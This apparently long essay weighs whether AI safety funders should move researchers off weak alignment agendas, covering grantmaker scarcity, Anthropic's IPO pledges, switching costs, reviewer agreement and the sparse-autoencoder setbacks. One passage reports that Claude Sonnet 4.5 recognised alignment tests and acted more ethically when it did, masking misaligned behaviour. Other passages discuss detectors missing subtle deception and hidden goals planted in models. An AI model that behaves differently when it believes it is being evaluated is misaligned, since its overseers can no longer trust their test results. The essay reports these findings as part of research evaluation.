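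Grantmaking may be the best alternative for some people now working on weak research agendas. One of Muehlhauser's readers thought that many current researchers would achieve much more by distributing tens of millions of dollars than by writing another paper. A grantmaker interviewed by Zurek was more cautious, because experienced safety researchers who move into grantmaking usually give up very valuable work. The shortages of grantmakers and research leaders overlap, since both jobs need people who can tell which projects are worth doing. Taking an excellent supervisor away from a strong agenda would be a mistake, but a researcher with good judgement and a disappointing agenda might be an ideal recruit.

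### The money from Anthropic's listing

Within months, much more money was in prospect. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) describes the share offering as the biggest on record. Anthropic's seven founders say they will donate 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The company is also putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. According to Inquisitr, the fund, staff pledges and company matches could provide a total of $156 billion for philanthropy.

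Very little of this was cash when trading began. Anthropic (2026) priced the offering at $83 a share and sold nearly all the shares itself. Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million shares, for just under $2 billion. When the offering closed the next day, the total was 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion, including extra shares sold to the banks that handled it. The founders can give shares away directly, but a charity would normally have to sell them before it could pay researchers. Insiders often have to wait some months after a listing before they sell.

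The value can also change quickly. At the first day's closing price of $97.17 a share, the founders' pledge would be worth about $131 billion. The $19 billion increase, which a fall in the share price could reverse just as quickly, is nineteen times what Coefficient Giving expected to direct from Good Ventures to AI in all of 2026.

The pledges are for philanthropy in general, and alignment may receive only a small part. If the founders gave away $112 billion evenly over ten years and 1% went to alignment, the field would gain $112 million a year. That would pay for about 370 researchers at $300,000 a year each, nearly half the technical field implied by McAleese's growth rate. At 5%, the field would gain $560 million a year, enough for almost 1,900 researchers. Even the smaller sum would pay for more than twice as many new researchers as the field currently adds in a year, so a donor could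 not spend it well on salaries straight away.

Distributing the money would take people too. If each grantmaker moved $30 million to $100 million a year, as Muehlhauser expects of new ones, alignment would need 6 to 19 more grantmakers to handle $560 million a year. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. But teams can grow quickly. Zurek notes that the charitable adviser Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled.

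Some organisations turn down money to protect their independence. METR assesses leading AI companies, so it accepts no funding from them or their employees. Anthropic's founders could not fund it directly, and money they gave through a foundation might raise the same doubts about its independence. A nonprofit with this policy could stay short of funds while less independent ones had more than they could use, although METR is not short at present.

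The listing may even make some people harder to hire, because safety researchers who own Anthropic shares have a strong reason to stay while the shares are rising. But others may now be rich enough to leave and work for a nonprofit, whatever it pays, or to fund their own project.

### Which people are scarce

The evidence of scarcity is strongest for senior researchers who can choose good problems and supervise others. Employers with money to hire report this shortage, and the large number of fellows will not relieve it quickly. Research managers, senior operations staff, security specialists and people who can evaluate advanced models also appear to be scarce, though the evidence for each is weaker. Experienced grantmakers are probably scarce too. How many more grantmakers the field needs depends on whether they can create good organisations, which nobody has shown publicly.

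Junior researchers, even very able ones, are generally not scarce. Employers compete for the few who need almost no supervision, but the typical graduate of a good fellowship is one of many similar candidates for limited supervision. Money is plentiful overall but short for some projects, such as those that Coefficient Giving will not support or that need a second funder.

These findings change the estimates for the two invented researchers described earlier. The recent fellow seemed to be the better one to move, because she would join a team with an empty post. But if a mentor's time limits the team, she takes a place from somebody almost as good. With *d* = 1, *q* = 0.95 and the other values unchanged, moving her changes output by 0.9 × (4.5 × 0.05 − 0.1) − 1, a loss of 0.89 units instead of a gain of 2.96. The field also saves a full salary of $300,000, so closing her place is worthwhile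 only if another unit of output costs less than about $340,000 elsewhere.

For the specialist, by contrast, moving looks better if the senior posts on the stronger agenda would otherwise stay empty, because she displaces nobody and the loss of 0.15 units becomes a gain of 0.45. If she can also supervise two fellows who would otherwise have no place, each adding 1 unit after subtracting the work she gives up to supervise them, the gain rises to 1.45. But she would first have to learn the new agenda well enough to teach it, which might take years. And if she already supervises two people on the weak agenda who have to stop when she leaves, the field also loses their output.

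## Whether researchers who leave an agenda move to a better one, and how they fare

The specialist in these estimates has an even chance of joining the stronger agenda, and keeps 60% of her output if she does. Both figures are guesses, but the result depends heavily on them. Economists have measured similar quantities in medicine and mathematics, where they can follow thousands of scientists through their grants and papers. In alignment, the evidence comes from two teams that shut down and a few individual careers.

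### Persuading scientists to change subject

Established scientists shift only slightly from their earlier work when offered money to study a new topic. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) examined grants on topics the NIH had chosen in advance. Scientists could apply for these grants or continue with their own ideas. Myers estimated how much each topic differed from a scientist's earlier work by comparing the wording of the NIH's call for applications with the scientist's published abstracts.

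The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) found that bigger grants attracted more applicants, but that researchers' similarity to the topic mattered much more. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers estimated the cost of getting scientists to change direction in a 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Shifting a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference, took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Dinerstein's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (2019) gives the example of a researcher developing a vaccine against one virus who agrees to work on another, using the same animals and methods. It also reports the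 extra $1 million but calls it a premium of about 65%. The two descriptions can't both be right, since $1 million is a fourfold increase on a grant of about $330,000 a year and a 65% increase on one of about $1.5 million. The abstract of the published version gives no figure, so the price is only a rough guide.

An NIH grant usually supports a laboratory rather than one person, so the price is even harder to apply to alignment. But if moving an established researcher one small step cost anything like $1 million a year, a funder would do better to hire three more people at $300,000 each instead. The move also might not last. Dinerstein reports that the grants raised the number of papers scientists produced by 16 to 24%, but that many scientists went back to their earlier interests when the money ran out. However, Myers finds that more productive scientists tended to pursue these grants, which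 may more than make up for the extra cost.

The scientists in this study could always turn the new topic down and apply for an ordinary grant. Closing an agenda puts more pressure on researchers because it takes away the funding for their current work. More of them may switch to another agenda as a result, but more may also leave the field.

Scientists also move when their subject becomes crowded. More than 1,000 mathematicians left the Soviet Union after 1992, and about a third of them settled in the United States. They were strongest in a few fields, such as differential equations, so some American mathematicians suddenly had many new rivals while others had hardly any. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) compared the two groups using 711,497 papers. Among Americans who had started out in one of the ten main Soviet fields, the chance that a later paper would fall outside those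 fields rose from 30–35% before the influx to about 50% by 2005. Americans who had started out in other fields showed no such change.

This gives premise 3 some support, because people did leave fields where one more person added less than before. But the shift took about five years to appear, and even at its peak, half of these mathematicians' papers were still in the old fields. They were also escaping competition, which is different from seeking the most valuable problems. Alignment researchers may respond even more slowly, because they know only roughly how many others share their agenda.

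The influx had less effect on mathematicians with more previous output, and almost none on the most prolific 1%. Mathematicians who probably had tenure were also less likely to try a new field. If alignment is similar, *p* will be lowest for the researchers whose time is worth most.

### What the movers lose

Mathematicians who changed field took longer to publish again. Before the influx, those who worked in the Soviet-style fields averaged 0.8 years between papers in those fields, but 2.3 years when the next paper was their first outside them. After 1992, that first outside paper took 5.1 years.

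These delays give a rough estimate of *t*, the share of output that a mover keeps, if we assume that the extra wait is lost time and that she then recovers completely. At the earlier rate she loses 1.5 years, so she keeps 70% of her output over five years. At the later rate she loses 4.3 years, so she keeps 14% over five years or 57% over ten. These averages probably exaggerate how much output a mover loses, because they compare different people, and mathematicians who had never tried another field before 1992 may already have been slower to adapt. After allowing for differences between individuals, Borjas and Doran found that the influx lengthened the wait by about a year more for mathematicians from the Soviet-style fields than for the rest.

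They suspect that the wait grew because so many people tried to move into the same areas at once. A funder could cause the same problem by closing a large agenda. Twelve interpretability researchers could probably find room elsewhere, but all 122 might get in one another's way.

Changing agenda in alignment should usually take less time than changing field in mathematics, where fields have little to do with one another. Borjas and Doran measured the distance between fields by how often papers in one cite papers in another. On a scale where 0 means the same field and 1 means the field cited least, the median distance was 0.99. By contrast, researchers in interpretability, control and evaluations experiment on the same language models and often use the same software. Someone who moves between these agendas might lose months rather than years. Moving from agent foundations to any of them is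 more like changing field in mathematics.

Among the mathematicians who moved, the most able had a shorter extra delay. Borjas and Doran therefore think that most of the best stayed because they gained from working near the talented newcomers, rather than because moving would have been harder for them. This is weak evidence against Nanda's worry that outstanding researchers may be excellent only in their own subfield. But the best mathematicians who moved had chosen to, presumably because they expected to do well, and researchers whose agenda closes have less choice.

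Hill and colleagues found a similar penalty across science and invention in *The pivot penalty in research* (2025). They measured how far each new paper or patent departed from its author's previous work, which they judged for papers by the journals cited. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had. Xiang, David and colleagues note in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) that the researchers who moved also had more trouble getting published. They add that Hill and colleagues attribute the penalty partly to the expertise, reputation and contacts that people leave behind in their old community.

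The loss of reputation makes the penalty a poor measure of *t*. Lacking expertise makes a researcher's work worse, but lacking a reputation may only mean that fewer people cite it, which hurts the researcher more than the field. An evaluator of the working-paper version raised other doubts in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025). Rewards for changing direction might arrive at a different time, for instance, or journals' preferences might have shifted. The evaluator also thought the benefits of moving deserved more attention.

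People at the start of their careers seem to lose much less. Xiang and colleagues analysed all 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to change subject. The average change lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. Students who changed subject and enrolled took longer to graduate, with a 10.7% lower chance of finishing at any given time. But they published about as much as other students and were cited about as often. They were no more likely to produce exceptional work, so the study does not support the hope that newcomers will make up for a slow start with breakthroughs.

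These students had moved between whole disciplines, which is usually a bigger step than moving between two kinds of experimental alignment research. That makes a *t* of 0.9 for the recent fellow look reasonable, or even cautious. But the university had chosen them from a much larger group of applicants, and those it rejected might have struggled more.

A recommendation from somebody in the new subject may also help. In Xiang and colleagues' main estimate, such a recommendation removed about three-quarters of the admission penalty, although the result was not statistically significant. The effect could be larger in alignment, where employers rely heavily on references from researchers they know. A funder considering closing an agenda could first pay its researchers to work on a joint project with the team the funder hopes they will join.

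### Where people went after two teams closed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did almost exactly what critics of weak agendas recommend when it parted ways with its agent foundations team. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI (2024) announced that the team would leave at the end of June, after deciding against giving it a different focus or keeping it as an independent group with its own funding. Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues planned to continue the same work as independent researchers rather than join a stronger agenda.

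In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to his team's closure, and later on applying for grants and jobs. He had now mostly stopped worrying about money so that he could get back to the questions he thought most important.

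The formula for closing one place assumes that anyone who doesn't join the stronger agenda stops contributing, so it leaves out researchers who continue their old work with other funding. Suppose a funder closes a weak agenda on which ten researchers each add 1 unit a year. Seven find other funding and continue the same work, two leave the field, and one joins the stronger agenda, where she adds 3 units but takes supervision time worth 0.1 units. The group now adds a net 9.9 units a year instead of 10. The field saves only two salaries, because other funders are paying the seven. If each of the seven also spends three months looking for funding, the field loses another 1.75 units in the first year.

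So closing the agenda may do little except change which funder pays for it. The original funder still gains if it has a better use for the money, but the argument about weak agendas is meant to be about researchers' time. To move the researchers, the funder would need other funders to agree with its judgement, or a job to offer that the researchers wanted more.

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI systems far more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded it. Leike said that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had come second to products. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), which draws on an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, reports that by August only about 16 of roughly 30 people working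 on the safety of highly advanced AI remained at the company. That total includes people from outside the Superalignment team. Kokotajlo thought the departures were uncoordinated, with people "sort of individually giving up".

Several of them continued similar research elsewhere. Leike went to Anthropic to lead a team with similar aims, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved there a few months later to focus on alignment. Pavel Izmailov, another former member of the OpenAI team, at first listed xAI as his next employer, but his CV now lists work on scalable oversight (the supervision of very capable models) at Anthropic. Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Some of those who stayed at OpenAI moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects.

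This team was closed for reasons other than a weak agenda, so its members had good reason to continue, and people with their skills could easily find a new employer. But in both cases, researchers who lost their team tended to keep their agenda and find new funding for it. That counts against premise 3, though a handful of prominent people is not enough to estimate *p*. A complete list of where the 14 or so OpenAI leavers and the MIRI group went, and what they worked on two years later, would be much better evidence. Anyone could compile most of it from public CVs and publications.

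### Moving out of interpretability

Tan chose to leave mechanistic interpretability after growing disappointed with what it could explain. He had worked on it for six months, partly as a trainee of Nanda's at MATS, and thought he was reasonably competent but had not got very far. He blamed a lack of good mentors and collaborators, poor self-management and his "mediocre research taste". The biggest problem was motivation, because he did not enjoy working on fundamental methods. In January 2025 he began a new MATS project with Owain Evans, whose group studies language models' behaviour without starting from a theory of what happens inside them.

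Within two months Tan was a co-author of *Emergent Misalignment*, one of the best-known alignment papers of that year. It showed that training a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. His value of *t* may therefore have been well above 1, a possibility usually left out of discussions of transfer losses. People on an agenda that doesn't suit them can become more productive by leaving it. But Tan had only six months of specialist knowledge to lose, and he joined a group with an experienced leader and a successful method. Someone who had led an interpretability team for five years would give up much more.

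In a comment below his essay, Tan discussed whether the skills he had learned in interpretability were useful elsewhere. He felt he had learned little about training, fine-tuning or evaluating language models, or about writing fast code for large experiments. He had learned not to fool himself, to improvise, and to quickly get a first result he could share. He valued these habits highly, but stressed that he was generalising from one person's experience.

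Nanda recommends interpretability to some beginners as technical training. Tan's experience suggests that it prepares people better for small, quick experiments than for work that needs a lot of engineering. Tan also warned that people can become isolated. He thought that researchers outside the big companies who specialised in sparse autoencoders (a tool for splitting a model's activity into simpler parts) were mostly producing work that interested only other interpretability researchers. If so, they may find it harder to get a job on another agenda, even if they would do well on it.

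Most people who go through fellowships like Tan's seem to stay in the field. According to Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded an organisation. Chris Clay's survey of several programmes found a similar share working on AI safety, though Clay gave several reasons to doubt it. Zurek thinks the share is unlikely to be much above 80% for late-stage fellowships as a whole, which take people further along in their path into the field. It could well be lower for programmes that are short or remote, or that admit people with little commitment to safety.

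This is weak evidence about *p*. It describes what people did after their training, not after their agenda was closed, and it counts people still on a weak agenda as successes. At best it gives a rough ceiling on *p*. If 80% of a closed agenda's researchers stayed in the field and half of those moved to a stronger agenda, *p* would be 0.4.

### Who can move whom

The people who want to reallocate researchers often have no power to do it. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, has estimated that over half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at the leading AI companies. He gave no calculation, and he was arguing that the companies' incentives shape the whole field's opinions about how hard alignment is. If his estimate is right, foundations have no direct control over most of the field's talent.

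His estimate looks surprising given McAleese's headcount, which puts only 90 of 604 technical researchers (15%) at the four large companies. For both to be right, the average company researcher would have to count for nearly six times as much as the average researcher elsewhere. More likely, McAleese missed many company staff. If the companies had 300 safety researchers, each would need to count for only 1.7 times as much.

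Company managers can change a team's work without anybody applying for a job, as happened when the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic turned to more practical research. Then *p* is close to 1 and nobody is displaced. *t* should also be high, because people keep their colleagues, code and models. Reorganising a team therefore loses much less research than closing it, at least when the new work is similar to the old. MIRI's leaders had the same option and rejected it, but they were moving towards public communication and policy, which are very different from the mathematics of agency.

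Managers' power has limits too. About half of the OpenAI researchers working on the safety of highly advanced AI left within months as the company focused on its products. A manager may also move people from a weak safety agenda to commercial work, which doesn't help alignment.

Foundations have more influence over researchers who have not yet chosen an agenda, because newcomers have less to unlearn and many enter alignment through fellowships that foundations pay for. The influx of Soviet mathematicians changed what new American mathematicians worked on, as well as what established ones did. The share of new American mathematicians who published their first paper in a Soviet-style field fell from 32% before 1992 to 25% afterwards.

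The field grows by 21% a year, so this influence adds up quickly. If every interpretability researcher stayed put but no newcomers joined them, interpretability's share of the technical field would fall from 20% to about 11% in three years. No one would have to retrain or leave the agenda. The obstacle would be finding enough mentors for the newcomers on other agendas.

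## How well anyone can tell a strong agenda from a weak one

Steering newcomers towards stronger agendas helps only if somebody knows which agendas those are. The estimates so far have taken each agenda's marginal output as given, but funders and managers have to rely on expert opinion, which may be wrong.

### Why good results can mislead

What matters in alignment is how future AI systems behave once they are much more capable than today's. Until those systems exist, researchers can only measure progress on substitutes, such as tests of current models, and a method can score well on these for the wrong reason. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model explicitly thinks about lying. That detector would pass a test made up of such cases but miss a model that deceives people more subtly.

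The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity linked to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Anyone who had judged Anthropic's alignment work by the first result would have given it too much credit.

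Waiting to see whether advanced AI turns out to be safe would not settle which agendas are strong either. Even if it does, it may be unclear which agendas helped, and by then it will be too late to reassign the researchers.

### How far safety researchers agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how often experienced safety researchers prefer the same research proposals. Its purpose was to test AI models, and the best of them did worse than the researchers, but the results for people are just as useful here.

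The team began with 93 proposals from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from each one to a question that might have prompted it, and the team wrote some others. For each of the 45 questions the team kept, a system built on the same model wrote three new proposals, making 135. Ten researchers from MATS and Constellation, an independent research centre, then assessed them, with six months to four years of experience in AI safety among the assessors. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs.

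Baig and colleagues found that when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another shared that preference 53% of the time before discussion, little better than chance, and 49% of the time afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only when the first researcher had discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident, which was true of fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

The 92 pairs in the final test are the clearest cases. In each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference was counted as the correct answer. To see whether others agreed, Baig and colleagues took scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person. These scores were higher for the same proposal 77% of the time. In 50 of the pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and comparing that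 researcher's two scores gave 83% agreement.

The 77% is a poor guide to ordinary choices, because Baig and colleagues had removed most of the difficult ones. But the researchers also had little time, about ten minutes per proposal including discussion, according to a reader of *TASTE*. Transcripts of the discussions suggest that more time would have helped somewhat, since about 37% of disagreements came from misreading, confusing text, unclear instructions or not knowing about earlier work.

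Another 44% of the disagreements would be harder to resolve. In about half of these, the researchers expected different things from a technique or from future AI systems. In the rest, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of making progress. Shlegeris and Wentworth have had years to think about whole agendas and still disagree about them, for much the same reasons.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the researchers were right, because nobody knows which proposal in each pair would do more for safety. If one proposal in each pair is better, then exactly one judge is right whenever two disagree, so the 23% of pairs on which they disagree add 11.5 percentage points to their average accuracy. On the other 77%, they are either both right or both wrong, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 11.5% to 88.5%.

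If the judges are equally good, do better than chance and make independent mistakes, 77% agreement means that each is right about 87% of the time. The original 53% agreement would mean that each is right about 62% of the time. But safety researchers often train in the same fellowships and read the same forums, so they probably share some mistakes, which would make them right less often than these figures.

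### How well grant reviewers do

Science funders have for decades asked experts to rank proposals. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) measured the reliability of scores in 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from the reviewers and their circumstances. The averages for the four funders ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good.

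Earlier studies found that a single reviewer's reliability was between 0.17 and 0.37. At those levels, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75. If alignment is similar, a reliable ranking could take up much of the time of the 10 to 20 people whose research taste yams trusts, and their time is the most valuable.

Choosing different reviewers might not reduce disagreement much. Specialists agreed with one another slightly less than general panel members did, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more. Consistent differences between reviewers explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The researchers add that some disagreement is healthy, because reviewers who always agree may be too alike to catch one another's mistakes.

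Results differ in other studies on how bad the problem is. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* describes an experiment, analysed by Elizabeth Pier, in which 43 experienced NIH reviewers showed no agreement about the quality of 25 real applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, however, so the reviewers were trying to separate good applications from excellent ones. Agreement was still low when 412 scientists assessed 48 NIH proposals, half of which had failed to win funding. But *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among reviewers of European Union research grants, even before they met to discuss their scores.

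Reviewers may recognise poor work more easily than the best work. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the top ones. Part of that gap is probably due to chance, since two reviewers will often both reject the same application if most fall below the standard for funding. Still, the gap suggests that a funder can trust experts more when they nearly all think an agenda is hopeless than when they are choosing between two respectable ones.

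Funders also want reviewers to predict which research will succeed. An analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers, even after controlling for the applicant's record. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall re-examined the 102,740 grants with scores in the best fifth, since applications with worse scores now seldom win funding. Within that group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, someone choosing by score would pick the more-cited one about 54% of the time.

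Both findings can be true. A slight advantage adds up for an agency that makes thousands of grants, but it is of little use to someone choosing between two agendas. Neither analysis could include applications the NIH had rejected, and reviewers may have been right to reject them. Citations would be an even less reliable measure of success in alignment, since researchers on a large agenda can generate many of them by citing one another.

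### What mistakes do to the expected gain

Suppose a researcher moves from the agenda a judge ranks lower to the one the judge ranks higher. The field gains 4 units of output if the ranking is right and loses 4 if it is wrong. With a judge who is right 70% of the time, the expected gain is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.6 units, or 40% of the gain with a perfect judge.

If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, a judge who is right with probability *a* keeps, on average, 2*a* − 1 of the gain a perfect judge would get. That is 24% at 62% accuracy and only 8% at 54%. Retraining and supervision subtract the same amount whether or not the judge is right. If the full gain is 4 units and they subtract 1, a judge who is right 70% of the time still gains 0.6 units, but one who is right 62% of the time loses 0.04.

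This calculation is too pessimistic if judges make most of their mistakes on close calls, which matter less. Suppose half of all choices are between agendas 10 units apart and half are between agendas 2 units apart. A judge who is right 85% of the time on the first kind and 55% on the second is still right 70% of the time overall, but keeps 60% of the possible gain. In the TASTE study, agreement between researchers rose from 68% to 83% when the first researcher's scores for two proposals on the same question were at least two points apart, though that is based on fewer than 20 comparisons.

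But a mistake can lose more than a success gains. If a funder breaks up a productive team that nobody can put back together, the loss may be 8 units instead of 4. If a correct decision still gains 4, a judge who is right 70% of the time gains only 0.4 units on average, before subtracting anything for retraining.

### What people predicted about interpretability

Several sceptics of interpretability published their doubts early, which makes it possible to check whether experts can recognise a weak agenda in advance. Shlegeris and Nanda think interpretability drew too many people. According to Wiblin, mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years.

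From 2023, many of its researchers put their hopes in sparse autoencoders. At any moment, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, *x*, which are hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a sum of "features":

***x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …**

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activity, and each *f* is that pattern's current strength. Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce *x* as accurately as possible while keeping nearly all the *f*s at zero. They hope each of the few remaining features will match an idea people can recognise.

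Anthropic found readable features in a very small model in October 2023, and in a version of Claude Sonnet, a much larger model, in May 2024. The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* advertised jobs in a field that was small but "growing quite quickly". In the July issue, Chris Olah, who leads the work at Anthropic, wrote about the "next five hurdles".

Charbel-Raphaël, a prominent sceptic who later co-founded a French centre for AI safety, had already published a long list of objections in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He argued that interpretability research mostly explained models' behaviour after the fact and was little use for predicting it. He doubted that it would help to catch deceptive models, and he thought other methods would usually do any practical job better. He also thought that conceptual advances were more urgent and that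 too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability.

Stephen Casper's predictions in *EIS XIII* (2024) were more precise. Two weeks before Anthropic's paper on Claude Sonnet, he listed ten things it might achieve and gave each a probability. By his own assessment, the paper achieved the first three, including a proof of concept for a useful kind of task. These were the only ones he had thought more likely than not. It did not achieve the other seven, such as finding and removing a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods could. His probabilities added up to 3.74, so the paper did slightly worse than he had expected.

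### What sparse autoencoders turned out to be good for

The most damaging evidence came in spring 2025 from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had worked on sparse autoencoders themselves. They tried to detect when a user wanted help with something harmful, even if the user disguised the request. They compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight and adds up the results. They trained both on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with unfamiliar disguises. They had expected sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar examples because the method relies on a few clear concepts.

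The linear probe was nearly perfect. A single feature from the autoencoder could not sort even the training examples properly. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar examples. Probes also did worse when Smith and colleagues gave them the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity instead of the original, which suggests the autoencoder was discarding relevant information.

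This experiment alone would not have made Smith and colleagues change direction, but other groups were getting similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that simple methods could match several of the autoencoders' apparent successes, such as spotting poor data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results repeatedly "tricked" the researchers, then disappeared once they tried hard to find a good simple alternative.

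When the Google DeepMind team announced its turn to pragmatic interpretability that December, it regretted how it had measured progress. For months it had tried to make sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activity more accurately with a given number of features, without knowing how accurate they had to be for the results to be useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he did not think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. He concluded that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but work less well than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

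In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data. Activation oracles, a newer tool, are language models trained to answer questions about a model's internal activity. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports that Fornasiere and colleagues built oracles from two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle was good at noticing the other model's fixation but often missed its own. A company that builds an oracle from a model it distrusts could therefore miss the problem it is looking for.

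Interpretability has also produced useful work, though it falls well short of the complete understanding of models that many researchers had hoped for. Anthropic's researchers restored a safety test that had stopped working on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the method that worked best was simple subtraction rather than a sparse autoencoder. In another experiment, researchers used sparse autoencoders to uncover a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model. By late 2026, Lindsey's team at Anthropic had shifted towards practical work of this kind.

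### Whether anyone could have known in time

A commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement called the disappointment "entirely foreseeable". The commenter had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 list of research problems, because of doubts about it, and blamed a culture of "genius worship" for the approach's long dominance. The team partly agreed. It thanked its colleague Rohin Shah for having been right about many of these points well before the team was, and named Shlegeris and Casper among those who had made them earlier.

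This is good evidence that some people saw the problem, but weaker evidence that a funder could have known whom to believe. Every large agenda has critics, and some of them will be right by luck. To tell luck from foresight, the funder would need a record of each critic's predictions, including the wrong ones. Casper has such a record, but it covers only his predictions of what one paper would contain, made two weeks before it came out. He also said he did not think research on sparse autoencoders was misguided.

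Charbel-Raphaël also changed his mind about interpretability. When he reviewed his post after the work of 2024, he stood by most of his priorities but was more optimistic about interpretability, largely because sparse autoencoders had worked surprisingly well. He also thought he had probably been wrong to worry that interpretability would do harm by helping to make AI more capable. A funder who followed his advice in 2023 would have avoided sparse autoencoders, and one who asked him again after the 2024 work would have heard a more hopeful answer shortly before the bad results arrived.

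Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, rejects this way of judging research altogether. In a 2023 reply to Charbel-Raphaël, he argued that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. He made a similar objection to Google DeepMind's change of direction, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of their theories before inventing them. Shah answered that the vast majority of progress comes from less ambitious work. Ngo is right that a few disappointing years do not prove that an ambitious agenda has failed, and the Google DeepMind team does not rule out success with more time. But his argument applies to almost any basic research, so it does not help a funder decide how many people should work on interpretability.

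Casper's complaint was easier to act on. He noted that researchers had been calling since at least 2016 for evidence that interpretability was useful in practice, and that Anthropic had still not compared its methods with simpler ones. Some readers thought Anthropic was right to find out first whether sparse autoencoders worked on a large model, since outsiders could not run that experiment. But outsiders could compare methods on smaller models, as Smith and colleagues eventually did, using fewer than 9,000 examples and a freely available model small enough for many university groups to run.

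So people only needed to notice that an important test was missing and that it needed fairly few resources. They didn't need to foresee the result. They could have noticed this by May 2024 at the latest, after many people had joined the field but before much of the work on sparse autoencoders. If 20 people work on a method for a year before somebody runs a test that was possible after six months, and the test changes their minds, the delay has wasted ten researcher-years.

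Google DeepMind's interpretability team now aims to find out within two weeks whether a new direction shows promise. It advises researchers who want to continue without a concrete test of their ideas to set a new deadline and extend it only once. Funders could ask for similar checks on any agenda whose methods work on current models. These checks would be much less useful for agent foundations, where a theorist may need years to produce anything an experiment could test.

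## Whether AI labour makes human researchers less scarce

The argument about weak agendas depends on the premise that capable researchers are scarce and nobody can produce many more of them quickly. AI agents, which are language models that run code and complete tasks by themselves, now do part of that research, and a funder can pay for more of them in minutes. If they are good enough, money can replace most of what the field loses when somebody spends a year on a weak agenda. But agents may only take over work that plenty of able juniors could already do, while creating more work for the people who choose problems and check results. Those people are already the scarcest, and the shortage of them would then get worse.

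### Ten failures that agents can reduce

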